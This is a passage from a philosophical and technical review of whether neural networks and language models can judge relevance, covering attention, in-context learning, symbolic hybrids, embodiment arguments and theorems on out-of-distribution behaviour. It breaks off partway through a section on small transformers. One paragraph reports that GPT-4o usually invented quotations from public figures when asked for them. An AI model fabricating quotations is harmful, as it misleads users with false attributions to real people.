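Attention selects among the tokens in the input, but much of what matters in a situation is not in the text. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes research on how models recall facts from their weights. Information about a subject builds up at the last token of its name, and attention carries information about the relation to later positions. Given "The sport that Michael Jordan played is", for example, facts about the player would collect at "Jordan", and the end of the sentence would also receive information from "sport". Together, these would favour "basketball" over his height or birthplace. Defenders mean something close to this when they say that an input calls up what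 is relevant to it.

### How a prompt changes what counts

Language models handle a far wider range of tasks than Webb's robot cricket. In *Understanding Large Language Models*, Keller and Eisenmann (2026) attribute much of this range to attention, which made it possible to train on massive data sets and so allowed one model to serve as a generalist. A generalist has to determine from its input what kind of task it has been given.

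In-context learning is the ability to pick up a task from the prompt, with no change to the weights. Given the prompt "banana – yellow, cherry – red, lime –", a capable model will continue with "green". Given "banana – b, cherry – c, lime –", it will continue with "l". The weights and the word "lime" are the same in both cases, but the fruit's colour matters in the first and its spelling in the second. Attention makes this possible by letting the model use the earlier pairs, and what they have in common, when it processes the end of the prompt.

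This partly answers the critics' argument that after training a network can use only the generalization it has learned. That is true here, but the generalization might be something like "find the pattern in these examples and continue it", which lets the present situation help determine what is relevant. A prompt can even introduce a category nobody has used before, which resembles Piaget's accommodation. But the change lasts only while the text remains in the model's input, whereas a child who has learned what a cow is does not need to be told again the next day.

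It is also uncertain whether a model that follows such examples has learned a new task or recognized an old one. Its training data must contain many lists of fruits and their colours. Millière and Buckner describe a transformer that Lake and Baroni trained on many small invented languages, so that it had to infer the rules of each new one from a few examples. The transformer matched human accuracy, but critics found that it failed on trivial variations.

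### What human writing records

Language models are trained on people's writing, which contains a great deal of evidence about what is relevant to what, though nobody gives the models a list. Someone writing a recipe tells the cook to heat the oven but does not mention that the kitchen walls will stay the same colour. A repair manual lists only the parts that could cause a fault. These choices reflect the writers' judgments about what was worth saying in the circumstances, and a model has to pick up many of these judgments to predict text well.

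Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, explain how training encourages a model to learn what is relevant. It learns to distinguish the Golden Gate Bridge from the Brooklyn Bridge if the distinction helps it predict what comes next, and it doesn't learn distinctions that never help. People who write about bridges have human interests, so the distinctions that help are largely the ones that matter to people. Learning from people might therefore be enough for a model to share our sense of what is appropriate, which would answer the Dreyfus brothers' suggestion that a network might require human needs and a humanlike body.

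Components' *Building Heideggerian AI*, an essay on Dreyfus and language models, goes further and argues that the success of neural networks vindicates him. Dreyfus believed that people mostly rely on know-how. For example, someone can choose a suitable present without consulting any rules. The essay argues that programs built on rules failed, and that networks succeeded because they learned from examples. This explanation fits well with his criticism of rules, but less well with his doubts about whether networks would generalize as people do.

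Learning from text has drawbacks. Brown points out that a model's knowledge of the world is second-hand and comes through language, which Churchland thought a poor medium for representing things. Writers also leave out facts either because they are irrelevant or because every reader already knows them, and the text does not show which. And a plausible continuation is not always appropriate. Components asked several models for quotations from public figures about random objects, such as what the tennis player Roger Federer said about pen holders. GPT-4o usually made one up. In ordinary text, a request for a quotation generally comes with a quotation, so this looks like a clear case of assimilation. But Claude always admitted that it knew of no such quotation. These models were from around 2024, and the difference between them suggests that learning from text did not make the tendency inevitable.

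The person who writes a prompt has usually left out most of what is irrelevant. *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (2025) tests models by restating the frame problem as a prompt in ordinary language. A good answer would show that a model can discuss the problem, and perhaps that it can sort the facts it is given. It would be weaker evidence that the model could pick out those facts itself, as a robot in a room would have to.

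### Why "it only predicts tokens" is a fallacy

Millière and Buckner argue that a language model trained to predict the next token may still have more sophisticated abilities. Some critics reject this without examining the evidence above. They infer from how developers trained a model that it only predicts the next token, and therefore that it cannot have any more sophisticated ability. Millière and Buckner call this argument the "redescription fallacy" and find two mistakes in it. First, developers train most models further after the prediction stage, for other purposes such as following instructions. Second, the goal that shaped a system does not fully describe what the system does. For example, natural selection favours animals that reproduce, but describing an owl only as reproducing would leave out how it hunts.

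Millière and Buckner describe a transformer that researchers trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The researchers could work out the state of the board from the model's internal activity. When they altered this activity as though a piece had changed colour, the model's next moves changed to suit the altered board. The model had learned to predict moves partly by tracking the pieces, although its training data never described them. However, later work suggests that it tracks the board with many local, sometimes conflicting rules rather than one consistent method.

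Researchers have found internal representations in full-sized language models too. Beckmann and Queloz discuss one in Claude 3 Sonnet that becomes active when the input describes the Golden Gate Bridge, names it in another language or shows a photograph of it. When researchers strengthened this representation, the model brought up the bridge whatever the topic. Asked for the highest-calorie food at McDonald's, it answered "The Golden Gate Bridge itself". The experiment shows that the representation affects what the model says, and suggests that the model normally stays on topic partly because such representations become active to the right degree at the right time.

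Exposing the fallacy defeats a bad argument against language models, but it does not show that they can judge what is relevant. Millière and Buckner take seriously the more careful sceptics, who say that models succeed by interpolating between memorized examples and become less reliable on cases far from those examples.

### Can fixed weights judge new cases?

The main objection to this reply is that training also fixes the matrices that produce the queries and keys. When attention seems to decide what is relevant in a new sentence, it uses a standard that was set beforehand. On this view, the critics' argument applies to attention as much as to any other part of the network. *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (2025) holds that AI still faces the frame problem. It compares the problem to handling cases outside the range a system was built for, but does not examine how attention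 works.

Defenders can reply that the matrices contain a way of calculating scores from context-dependent vectors, not a stored score for each pair of words. A pocket calculator's circuits are fixed too, yet it can multiply two numbers that nobody has multiplied before. In a transformer, each layer's results become the next layer's input, so many fixed operations can combine to give a judgment that appears nowhere in the training data. But unlike a calculator's procedure, which is correct for every pair of numbers it can display, a procedure learned from examples may be correct only for inputs that resemble those examples. The reply shows that fixed weights do not rule out good judgments about new cases, but not how far any particular model can make them.

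Some models have learned general procedures that don't depend on particular content. Marcus doubted that networks learn to use variables as people do. Millière and Buckner report an experiment that bears on this doubt, in which Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on short programs. If a program sets a to 5, b to a and c to b, the model has to follow the chain back to find that c is 5. Early in training, it relied on shallow shortcuts tied to particular contents. Later it developed a mechanism that passed information along the chain whatever the names and values were. The philosopher Nicholas Shea distinguishes content-specific computation, in which a step depends on what the particular input represents, from computation that applies one rule to any content. Training alone moved the model from content-specific computation to the general kind, although only on an artificial task.

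A model can also do more computation than its fixed number of layers allows in one pass by writing out intermediate steps, as reasoning models do, because each step becomes part of the input for the next. Millière and Buckner note that this lets models solve problems they cannot solve in a single pass. They also discuss the work of Kambhampati and colleagues, who doubt that the written steps amount to reasoning. Whether the steps are logically valid can have little to do with whether the final answer is correct, and models sometimes do better after training on steps that make no sense. So a model that writes "the colour of the walls is irrelevant" may not have reached its answer by ignoring their colour.

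A language model that has a general procedure does not always follow it. The argument "All flowers need water and roses need water, so roses are flowers" has a true conclusion that does not follow from its premises, since the same reasoning would show that cows, which also need water, are flowers. Millière and Buckner describe evidence that language models can form a mechanism for judging such arguments by their structure, whatever they are about, and that knowledge stored elsewhere in the model can override it when the two conflict. The model may then accept the argument because it has learned that roses are flowers. People make this mistake too, and Lampinen and colleagues (2024) found that language models tend to go wrong on the same kinds of argument.

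## The case that the design must change

A language model can have a general procedure for judging arguments and still accept a bad argument about roses, for example, because of what it has learned about them. Some researchers doubt that more training will fix such faults and think the design of networks has to change. Some would add parts that a standard network lacks, such as an explicit memory or a system of symbols. Others hold that things are relevant only to a being with a body and needs. If they are right, extra parts would not be enough.

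### Two kinds of computation

*Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks* (Shea, 2021) makes the distinction between content-specific and general computation precise by asking what makes a computational step good. A step is good if a true input leads to an output that is also true, or at least likely to be. It is content-specific if it meets this standard only because of what its particular input and output represent. For example, a network that labels photographs turns certain patterns of brightness into the word "train". This works because those patterns usually come from pictures of trains, and it doesn't help the network label pictures of cherries.

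The inference "All sparrows fly, Abe is a sparrow, therefore Abe flies" uses a procedure that would also work for salmon that swim, or for anything else, so Shea calls it non-content-specific. His distinction is broader than Marcus's point about variables, because it covers this inference even though the inference contains no variables, only sparrows, flying and Abe.

A network's units follow a general procedure, since they multiply and add in the same way whatever the picture shows. Shea's claim is about the patterns of activity across whole layers, which represent things such as trains. He thinks a basic network's steps at that level are mainly content-specific, because it has to learn a separate response to each kind of picture. This also helps explain catastrophic forgetting, a network's tendency to lose what it has learned when trained on something new.

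A system that relies on content-specific steps needs a great many of them when the right action depends on the past. Shea illustrates this argument, which he takes from Gallistel and King, with an animal that should turn left at a lone pine because it saw nearly ripe fruit elsewhere some days ago. If the animal had only learned responses, it would need a suitable one for every possible history. If it makes one of ten possible observations each day, there are 100,000 histories of five days and ten billion of ten days. An animal that can store "nearly ripe fruit" and retrieve it later does not need all these responses. However, the argument overstates how many steps a deep network needs. As Shea notes, later layers can reuse the results of earlier ones, so the network does not need a separate entry for each case.

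Some systems have an explicit memory. One that plays video games records each screen it encounters, the action it took and the reward that followed. It compares each new screen with all the stored ones and estimates the value of each action from past results, giving more weight to those from similar screens. It makes this comparison the same way whatever is on the screen, and it can learn from a single experience.

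But the memory brings back the problem that Dennett's R2D1 had, because each stored experience gives the system more to examine. Shea acknowledges this problem and suggests retrieving only memories with relevant contents, as the brain appears to do. Something must then determine which contents are relevant. Two screens can look alike but differ in the one respect that matters, so retrieving the right memories depends on a good measure of similarity. In some of these systems, a neural network learns that measure, so much of the judgment of relevance still depends on the network.

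Networks can also learn non-content-specific computation, as Shea accepts. He mentions a system that learned to tell which item plays a given role in a story, even when the answer went against correlations in its training data. That system had an explicit memory, so the transformer Wu and colleagues trained to follow chains of variables is better evidence that a network can do this without one, although its task was artificial. Since a standard network can have general procedures, the case for extra parts has to be that they make such procedures more reliable or easier to learn.

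### Would symbols help?

In 2018 Marcus called for hybrid systems, in which neural networks would handle perception and programs that manipulate symbols would handle abstract rules. Shea discusses a model of this kind by Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli, in which a network learns to represent particular things and a symbolic system reasons about the relations between them, whatever those things are. Such a system could work out that a parent's parent is a grandparent in any family, including one it has never encountered.

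Symbols would have prevented the trouble Marcus's early networks had with odd numbers, but it is less clear that they would help with relevance. The frame problem first arose in programs made of symbols and rules, and a rule that applies to everything does not indicate when it is worth applying. R1D1's proof that moving the wagon would not change the colour of the walls was valid but irrelevant to the robot's task.

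A defender of hybrids can reply that the network would choose which rules to apply. This arrangement is sensible and might prevent many errors of reasoning, but it relies on the network to judge what is relevant, which is the ability in dispute.

### Concepts as a link between stores of knowledge

*Concepts at the Interface* (Shea, 2024) describes how two kinds of computation might work together in people. Shea treats a concept as an element of a thought that also gives access to stored information, such as beliefs, images, motor skills and feelings. For example, nobody has stored facts about a skiing crab in a graduation gown, but people can imagine one by drawing on what they have stored about crabs and skiing, and can then ask whether the gown is flapping in the wind. Thinking brings this information together in a shared space, where each piece can affect the others. At a party, someone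 who expects an awkward conversation with the nearest group may therefore take a physically harder route through the room.

In a review also titled *Concepts at the Interface*, the philosopher Machery (2026) explains how this is supposed to help with the frame problem. Through long learning, each specialized store acquires many assumptions about what goes with what. It applies them all at once, as a deep network does, without searching through them. Concepts let a person run these stores on imagined situations and then reason about the results. Shea argues that a person can "approximate an isotropic search for relevance" by using several stores with different assumptions. "Isotropic" is Fodor's word for thinking in which anything one knows might be relevant.

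Machery doubts that this is enough. If a concept leads only to certain stores, the person may miss something relevant in another, but if it leads to all of them, it no longer narrows the search. Shea says that concepts can change what counts as similar within a store. But similarity is not relevance, and the changes help only if they are relevant. I think this last objection is the hardest to answer, and the crab example illustrates it.

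The images are easy to form because Shea has supplied the crab, the skiing and the gown, but it is harder to think of the right ideas in the first place.

In *Symposium on Concepts at the Interface*, Shea claims only that hybrid thinking lets people partly avoid the frame problem and partly solve it, so some of this criticism doesn't refute the claim. People do overlook relevant facts, and a theory that implied they never did would be wrong. But Shea still has to explain the cases that impressed Fodor, in which someone sees that a fact from a distant subject is relevant.

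In the same reply, which responds to a commentary by Sarah Fisher, Shea says that current chatbots based on language models do not think in this hybrid way. For example, they seem to lack a map of space and the representations that people use to sense and move. He allows that a model might learn from text how colours resemble one another, which could count as a specialized store for colour. Developers can also add pictures and video or connect a model to a robot. Shea is unsure whether a machine could soon combine such different representations into one picture of a situation, in what he calls a "global playground".

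### Competition for a global workspace

In 2005 the AI researcher Murray Shanahan and the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed a way to do without a central judge of relevance. Their proposal uses Baars's global workspace theory, according to which the mind contains many specialist processes that work in parallel. The processes compete for access to a workspace of limited capacity, which broadcasts the winner's message to all of them. The message prompts new responses, and the competition starts again.

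Suppose the message is that Granny is coming to dinner. A process for her tastes might respond with osso buco, and one for shopping might respond with her remark about veal. Each only has to respond if the message bears on its own subject, so neither has to search everything the host knows. Because the processes work at the same time, adding more need not slow the host down.

The competition still has to favour the right process. If the strongest signal wins, a response may win because it is habitual or alarming rather than relevant. This does not refute the proposal, because learning could adjust the strength of the signals, but learning would then largely determine what is treated as relevant, as it does in attention. Attention usually passes on a weighted mixture of many things, whereas a workspace lets little through at a time and makes every process respond to it. That could help a system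 use a fact in one task that it had learned in another.

### Bodies, skills and brain dynamics

Hubert Dreyfus argued for a more drastic change in *Why Heideggerian AI Failed*. He drew on the German philosopher Martin Heidegger, who held that people hear a motorcycle or a creaking wagon without first hearing pure noise and working out what it means. As Wheeler explains, Dreyfus thought that skills work similarly. Someone who knows a city does not need to consult a stored description of it, because experience has changed how the streets look and which way the person feels drawn to turn. If a response goes badly, the person learns to distinguish such situations more finely. Situations that mattered in the past also stay on the edge of awareness and can shift the person into a different context.

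Wheeler objected that a description of human experience does not explain how a physical system could work this way. Dreyfus answered with the neuroscientist Walter Freeman's account of the brain. Freeman observed that when an animal learns to respond to a new smell, even patterns of brain activity not directly involved shift. If the patterns are pictured as valleys in a landscape, brain activity settles into one as a ball would, and each experience slightly reshapes the whole landscape. Past experience therefore affects how the brain responds to a stimulus from the start, so there is no neutral description to which the brain must later add significance.

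This fits Dreyfus's view well, but it does not clearly separate brains from artificial networks. A network's memories also share the same weights, so learning one thing can alter its responses to others. In a network these changes often cause catastrophic forgetting, whereas Freeman thought that in a brain they fit each new memory into the rest. The contrast may show that networks need a better way of learning, but it does not show that they need a living body.

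Wheeler agrees with Dreyfus that something like Freeman's dynamics probably explains how people move between contexts, but he rejects Dreyfus's claim that internal representations always bring the frame problem with them. His counterexample is a robot that Franceschini and colleagues built to reach a light without hitting anything. Its main visual system detects only movement. As the robot moves, it makes a temporary map of the directions in which it has detected obstacles, combines this with the direction of the light, and chooses a heading as close to the light as the obstacles allow. It represents an obstacle only as a region to avoid, without working out its shape or absolute position, so it doesn't need a further step to decide what the obstacle has to do with its task.

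The robot shows that a system can have representations without a regress, at least in a single context. For changes of context, Wheeler turns to GasNets, networks in which a simulated gas spreads from some units and changes how others respond. Evolutionary algorithms have produced GasNets that control robots in simple homing and discrimination tasks, which are far easier than coping with an open-ended range of situations. GasNets are themselves artificial neural networks. If Wheeler is right, a standard network needs different dynamics, but a machine could in principle have them.

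### Is finding what is relevant beyond computation?

Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, argue that changing the program would not be enough. "Relevance realization" is their term for an organism's ability to pick out what matters to it. One of them, the cognitive scientist John Vervaeke, had already written about it with Timothy Lillicrap and Blake Richards in 2012. Together with the summary that Jaeger gave for a talk, the argument runs roughly as follows:

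1. An agent can apply rules of inference only to a well-defined problem.
2. The world does not present organisms with well-defined problems, so they must first pick out what is relevant.
3. No algorithm can do this, because the process is beyond formalization.
4. All organisms can do it, from bacteria to humans, because of the way they produce and maintain themselves.
5. Cognition depends on this ability, so it is not computational.

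The first two premises are plausible if "rules" means rules that an agent consults, but they do not establish the third. A process can follow an algorithm without consulting rules about its problem, or even having a description of the problem. A computer can run Webb's model of the cricket, which responds to the right song without any rule about which sounds are relevant.

Jaeger and colleagues could reply that Webb had already defined the cricket's problem, just as engineers choose a network's loss. This is a fair point about the cricket, but it is weaker for a language model, because the objective of predicting the next token leaves open almost everything about what matters in a particular conversation.

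The fourth premise is right about something important. Sugar matters to a bacterium because the bacterium needs it to live, and nothing matters to a stone in this way. But a system may be able to work out what is relevant to someone else, as a vet can tell what matters to a sick cow without sharing the cow's needs. Vets, like other people, may have learned what it is for something to matter from having needs of their own, but the argument does not show that this is the only way to learn it.

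Bacteria are also poor evidence about the harder part of the problem, because they maintain themselves but do not move between tasks as different as cooking, botany and repairing a bicycle. Jaeger describes cognition as an evolutionary elaboration of the basic agency that all organisms have. If so, the elaboration must explain much of people's flexibility, and the argument gives no clear reason why a machine could not have something similar. *Scaling Relevance Realization from Life to Mind* even draws implications for AI development from its account of relevance realization.

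The lack of a good theory does not settle the matter either. *What active inference still can't do* reports that researchers generally accept that nobody has comprehensively explained how agents find what is relevant. It rejects a recent attempt based on active inference, a framework that explains perception and action as ways of reducing surprise. We would expect this lack of an explanation if no algorithm could find what is relevant, but also if one could and nobody had discovered it.

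Barth (2024), in *Representational Cognitive Pluralism*, suggests that people get their sensitivity to relevance from culture. Barth argues that people cannot learn it through innate mechanisms, because even with those mechanisms, learning already depends on picking out the relevant features. In Barth's view, culture supplies information and also shapes how people process it. If this is right, having a body and needs is not enough. Training on human writing might supply some of what is missing, but a network would have to acquire people's ways of selecting information as well as the information.

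### What a standard network should fail at

If Shea and Marcus are right, a network without extra parts should often fail to apply a familiar procedure to unfamiliar content. It might infer that Abe the sparrow flies but fail to infer that he swims when the premises say that all sparrows swim. Researchers can test this by changing the content of a problem while keeping its structure. They can also add a memory or a symbolic system and see whether errors fall, keeping the training data and computation equal. If ordinary training made a standard network just as reliable on new content, the case for these parts would be much weaker.

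The workspace proposal suggests a different failure: a system has the relevant fact but does not use it. A model might correctly answer that the ferry does not run on Sundays, then plan a Sunday trip that depends on the ferry. Shea's idea of a global playground points to the same weakness, especially when the facts come from different sources, such as a picture and a written instruction. To test for this failure, researchers would first have to check that the model can give each fact when asked.

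If Dreyfus and Wheeler are right, neural networks should fail worst when the context changes. A household robot might make tea well in many kitchens but keep making it after a cupboard catches fire. If it had trained on kitchen fires, it might stop, but it should then fail when interrupted by something else it hasn't trained on. Adding a store of facts or rules should help little, while the continually changing dynamics that Wheeler describes should help more. A real kitchen would test this better than a written description of one.

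Jaeger and colleagues have to predict that no algorithm, whatever its architecture, will cope with an open-ended range of new situations. This is harder to check, because a defender could explain any success by saying that the designers had defined the problem beforehand. To make the claim testable, its defenders would have to name in advance a task that counts as undefined, and accept a computer's success at that task as evidence against the claim.

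## What theory and small test models show about unfamiliar inputs

Two theorems seem to come close to proving that neural networks can only fit new cases to learned categories, but neither implies that networks must misjudge unfamiliar cases. According to one, a common kind of network becomes almost certain of its answer when its input is extreme enough. According to the other, a trained network's output is roughly a weighted sum of similarities to its training examples. Experiments on small networks suggest that the same design can either fit new cases to learned categories or handle them by a general procedure, depending on its training.

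### Confidence far from the training data

A network that has to label a teapot as a cat, a dog or a horse could express doubt by dividing its probability evenly among the three. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that many networks instead give nearly all the probability to one label when the input is extreme enough. Their theorem covers networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on a positive sum unchanged and replace a negative one with 0.

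The effect is easiest to see in a network without biases, the constants that units usually add to their sums. Multiplying every number in the input by ten makes every sum in the first layer ten times larger. ReLUs preserve this factor, so it carries through each layer to the scores. If the scores for two categories were 1.0 and 0.5, they become 10 and 5, and softmax raises the probability of the leading category from 0.62 to 0.99. The extra confidence has no basis, because the input has the same pattern as before, only stronger.

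With biases, the proof needs another step. Each unit is either on, passing its sum along, or off. As long as no unit switches, every score is a constant plus a fixed multiple of each input number. The switching points divide all possible inputs into a finite number of convex regions, meaning that a straight line between two points in a region stays inside it. An input that moves away from zero in a straight line therefore cannot re-enter a region it has left, and must eventually stay in one. From then on, the gap between the highest score and the others keeps growing, and softmax pushes the probability of the highest-scoring category towards 1. The exception is a region where two categories' scores depend on the input in exactly the same way, which is very unlikely in a normally trained network.

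The theorem does not directly apply to images, because the brightness of a photograph cannot grow without limit. It also does not cover transformers, because attention multiplies parts of the input together. But Hein and colleagues also took images of random noise and scaled them up until a network trained on handwritten digits assigned 99.9 per cent confidence to one digit. The median factor needed was only 1.5. When they forced the pixel values back into the range allowed for images, the network was still more than 95 per cent confident about nearly 99 per cent of the images.

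Ordinary unfamiliar photographs had a milder effect. A network trained on ten kinds of animals and vehicles assigned its top category an average probability of 95 per cent for new images of those kinds, and 80 per cent for photographs of house numbers. It still fitted the house numbers to its learned categories, with slightly less confidence. Since none of the categories applied, a probability of 10 per cent for each would have been a better answer.

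Learning from examples does not always have this effect. A radial basis function network computes its scores from the distances between the input and its training examples, and each example's influence fades with distance. Hein and colleagues proved that the probabilities it assigns to the categories become nearly equal when an input is far from all the examples. So a system that only compares new cases with old ones can still detect that a case is unlike any of them.

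Designers can also train a ReLU network to spread its probabilities across its categories when given noise images. In one version of this training, the animals-and-vehicles network's average confidence fell from 80 to 26 per cent on house numbers, which look nothing like its categories. But its confidence stayed at 76 per cent on photographs of other everyday things, which look similar to its categories. The network became no less accurate on its own categories.

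### Falling back on a constant answer

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found the opposite tendency. They trained networks on eight data sets, mostly of images, and tested them on altered or restyled versions, such as sketches in place of photographs. The less familiar the inputs, the closer the outputs came to a single constant answer, usually near the best one a network could give without using its input. For a classifier, that answer is a set of probabilities matching each category's share of the training data. If half of the training photographs showed cats, 30 per cent dogs and 20 per cent horses, a very strange photograph would tend to get probabilities near 50, 30 and 20 per cent.

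Training shapes a network's weights to respond strongly to patterns that are common in the training data. An unfamiliar input matches these patterns less well, so its signal shrinks from layer to layer. The output then depends mostly on the biases, which are the same for every input. After training, these biases produce roughly the best constant answer.

This does not contradict Hein's theorem, which is about making the numbers in an input larger and larger. Kang and colleagues mostly rotated, blurred or restyled images, which changes the pattern without making the numbers much larger. The experiments with house numbers also fit the tendency, since the network was less confident about house numbers than about its own categories. But its confidence was still 80 per cent, far from the constant answer.

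Whether the constant answer is cautious depends on what the designers train the network to predict. Kang and colleagues set a task that gave 1 point for a correct category, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. With ten equally common categories, a blind guess earns −3.5 points on average, so declining is the best constant choice. A network trained to predict the points declined more often as the images became noisier. A standard classifier almost never declined, because declining was never the right answer in its training.

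The tendency has exceptions. One network estimated people's ages from photographs, and its estimates rose as the researchers added speckled noise. They suggest that it had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. Adversarial examples, inputs altered to fool a network, also moved the output away from the constant answer. In both cases, the input contained something that the network responded to strongly. The fallback therefore seems to work best when an input resembles nothing in the training data, and it fails when the input resembles the wrong thing. Critics are mostly concerned with the second situation, as with the soldier's name "Mehl", which looked exactly like the word for flour. Even when the fallback works, the network has only become less responsive to its input and has not determined what is relevant.

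### Is a trained network a sum of similarities?

Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, gives the most direct mathematical argument that networks assimilate. A kernel machine is an older kind of learning system. It stores training examples, measures the similarity of a new input to each of them with a function called the kernel, and adds up the results. Domingos proved that any model trained by gradient descent, the usual method of making small corrections to the weights, has an output of roughly this form:

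y = a₁K(x, x₁) + a₂K(x, x₂) + … + aₘK(x, xₘ) + b

Here x is the new input, x₁ to xₘ are the training examples, and K is the similarity. The number aᵢ reflects how strongly example i drove the training, and b is the output before training began. The formula comes from following what training does to the answer for x:

1. For any input, one can list how much the output would change if each weight increased slightly. This list is the gradient, written ∇y.
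2. At each step of training, every example pushes the weights along its own gradient, and the push depends on the network's error on that example.
3. The push also changes the output for x, to the extent that the gradients of x and the example overlap. The overlap is the sum of the products of their entries.
4. Adding up these changes over the whole of training gives the difference between the final output and the original one.

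The similarity between x and a training example is the overlap of their gradients, added up over training:

K(x, xᵢ) = ∫ ∇y(x) · ∇y(xᵢ) dt

The formula helps explain why Marcus's networks, trained to copy even numbers, answered 14 when given 15. In the simplest case, a linear model, the overlap between two numbers is the number of binary places where both have a 1. The number 12 (1100) has an overlap of 2 with both 14 (1110) and 15 (1111). Since every training number ends in 0, the last digit of 15 never adds to the overlap, and 15 is as similar to every training example as 14 is. Training therefore changes the model's output for both numbers by the same amount.

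Domingos concludes that deep networks in effect memorize their training data and match new inputs to it. He doubts the view, held by many researchers, that the networks discover new ways of representing the data. He thinks the formula explains why they can fail on inputs far from their training examples.

One objection is that the formula does not describe a true kernel machine, in which each example has a fixed weight, because Domingos's aᵢ and b change with the new input, as he acknowledges. In *Can neural networks extrapolate?* (2022), Courtois, Morel and Arias trace this to a step in the proof that multiplies and divides by K, and find the resulting weights "difficult to interpret". *The Quantum Path Kernel* (2022) makes the same criticism.

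Later work has largely answered this objection. *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models* (Bell, Geyer and colleagues, 2023) derives a version for classifiers in which the weights do not depend on the new input. This version is exact if the network starts with the same output for every input. Unlike Domingos's proof, it does not assume extremely small training steps. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (Guo, He and Morel, 2026) extends the result to the usual training methods, which use random batches of examples.

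A more serious problem is that training also shapes the similarity measure. The designer of an ordinary kernel machine usually chooses the measure, but K depends on how the weights change during training, and therefore on the data. Domingos points out that two inputs can be far apart as lists of numbers and still be close by this measure. In experiments by Guo and colleagues, the measure increasingly reflected the categories the network was learning. They also note that modern networks do much better than kernel machines whose measure comes from an untrained network.

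So the theorem doesn't specify which inputs a network treats as similar, the same problem Goodman's emeralds raised. A network that copied every digit correctly and one that always wrote 0 at the end would both satisfy the formula. Since the formula also holds for networks that have learned a general procedure, it can't show that networks lack one.

The learned measure also need not fade with distance, unlike the measure in a radial basis function network. Bell and colleagues found high confidence in regions far from any training example, which fits Hein's theorem.

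Researchers have to test case by case whether a network can generalize beyond its training examples. Courtois and colleagues tested networks on tasks of increasing difficulty. The networks found the right rule and applied it perfectly on the simplest tasks, but on harder ones, such as recovering a shape from its boundary, they failed on inputs too different from those in training.

### Why "overfitting" is usually the wrong word

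An overfitted network does badly even on fresh data from the same source as its training data, though people often use "overfitting" to describe failures in unfamiliar situations. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) describes an extreme case, in which the labels on small photographs in ten categories were replaced with random ones, so that a cat might be labelled a truck. A network with about 1.6 million adjustable numbers learned every random label, but it was right on only 9.78 per cent of new photographs, about the rate expected from guessing.

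The same network, trained in the same way on the true labels, also fitted all its training data, but it classified 85.75 per cent of the new photographs correctly. A perfect fit therefore does not show that a network has only memorized its examples.

This was puzzling because classical theory gives no reason to expect good results on new data from a model that can fit anything. The experiment also counts against the idea that large networks only seem so flexible and are really limited to simple patterns by their design or training. As *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains, a network limited in this way could not have fitted the random labels. The usual safeguards against overfitting don't explain the good results either. When Zhang and colleagues cropped the training images at random and penalized large weights, accuracy on new photographs rose only to 89.05 per cent.

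Researchers call this combination of a perfect fit and good predictions "benign overfitting", although overfitting usually means that a model predicts new data poorly. It can occur to some degree even when part of the training data is wrong. When Zhang and colleagues randomized only some of the labels, the networks memorized the wrong labels and still learned something from the rest, though they made more errors on new data as the share of random labels grew.

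A network can also memorize its training data before it finds a general solution. Beckmann and Queloz discuss "grokking", in which a network first fits its training data but does badly on new data, then abruptly improves on new data if training continues. The network's internal complexity often falls at the same time, which suggests that a simpler general solution has replaced many memorized cases.

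Several networks can do equally well on fresh data from the same source and still behave differently on other data, because the training data do not determine which generalization they learn. Researchers call this underspecification. It resembles the Dreyfus brothers' worry about networks with different starting weights, except that here the networks agree on the fresh data as well as the training data.

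A network can therefore fit its training data perfectly, do well on fresh data from the same source, and still fail in new conditions. The tank detector in the legend failed because it had learned a shortcut, not because it had overfitted. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in the conditions that matter.

### Why almost every new photograph is an extrapolation

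Marcus's description of what networks do as "interpolation" can also be misleading. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, use a common geometric definition. An input counts as interpolation if it lies inside the convex hull of the training examples, the smallest shape without dents that contains them all. They argue that this almost never happens when inputs have more than about 100 dimensions.

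To see why, suppose that each input is a list of independent random numbers and that there are 100 training examples. The first number of a new input has a 99 in 101 chance, or about 98 per cent, of falling within the range of the first numbers in the examples. All of the first 100 numbers fall within their ranges only about 14 per cent of the time, and all of the first 1,000 almost never do. An input can also be within every range and still lie outside the hull.

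Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem about points spread evenly through a d-dimensional ball. When d is large, a new point is likely to fall inside the hull of the examples only if there are more than about 2^(d/2)/d of them, which is about 11 trillion for 100 dimensions. The same thing happens with real photographs, although they vary less freely. The researchers used a trained network that internally represented each photograph in a large collection as a list of 512 numbers. When they used 10 of these numbers, 90 per cent of the test photographs fell inside the hull of the training photographs. With 30 numbers, only 1 per cent did.

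*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had also noted that generalizing from such data requires extrapolation, even when new inputs come from the same source as the training data. Networks that classify new photographs well are therefore extrapolating in this sense.

Marcus's experiment shows that the hull is the wrong boundary. Binary numbers correspond to the corners of a cube (or its higher-dimensional equivalent, if they have more than three digits), and no corner lies inside the hull of the others. The new even numbers that his networks copied correctly were therefore outside the hull, just as 15 was. But 15, unlike those numbers, differed from the training examples in a digit that had been the same in all of them.

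*Over-parameterization* (2022) reports that all test images in its studies fall outside the convex hull of the training data, but calls the extent of the extrapolation "significant yet limited". How far and in what direction an input lies outside the hull probably matters more than whether it lies outside. Millière and Buckner's definition of interpolation avoids the geometric problem, but only by relying on an appropriate notion of similarity.

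### Small transformers trained on invented tasks

It is hard to know which inputs are new to a large language model, but researchers can control everything in a small transformer's training. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023) describes transformers trained on problems in which a hidden rule links inputs to outputs. The prompt gives examples of the rule, and the transformer has to predict the next output. The researchers varied the number of different rules in the training data but kept the total number of training sequences at 128 million.

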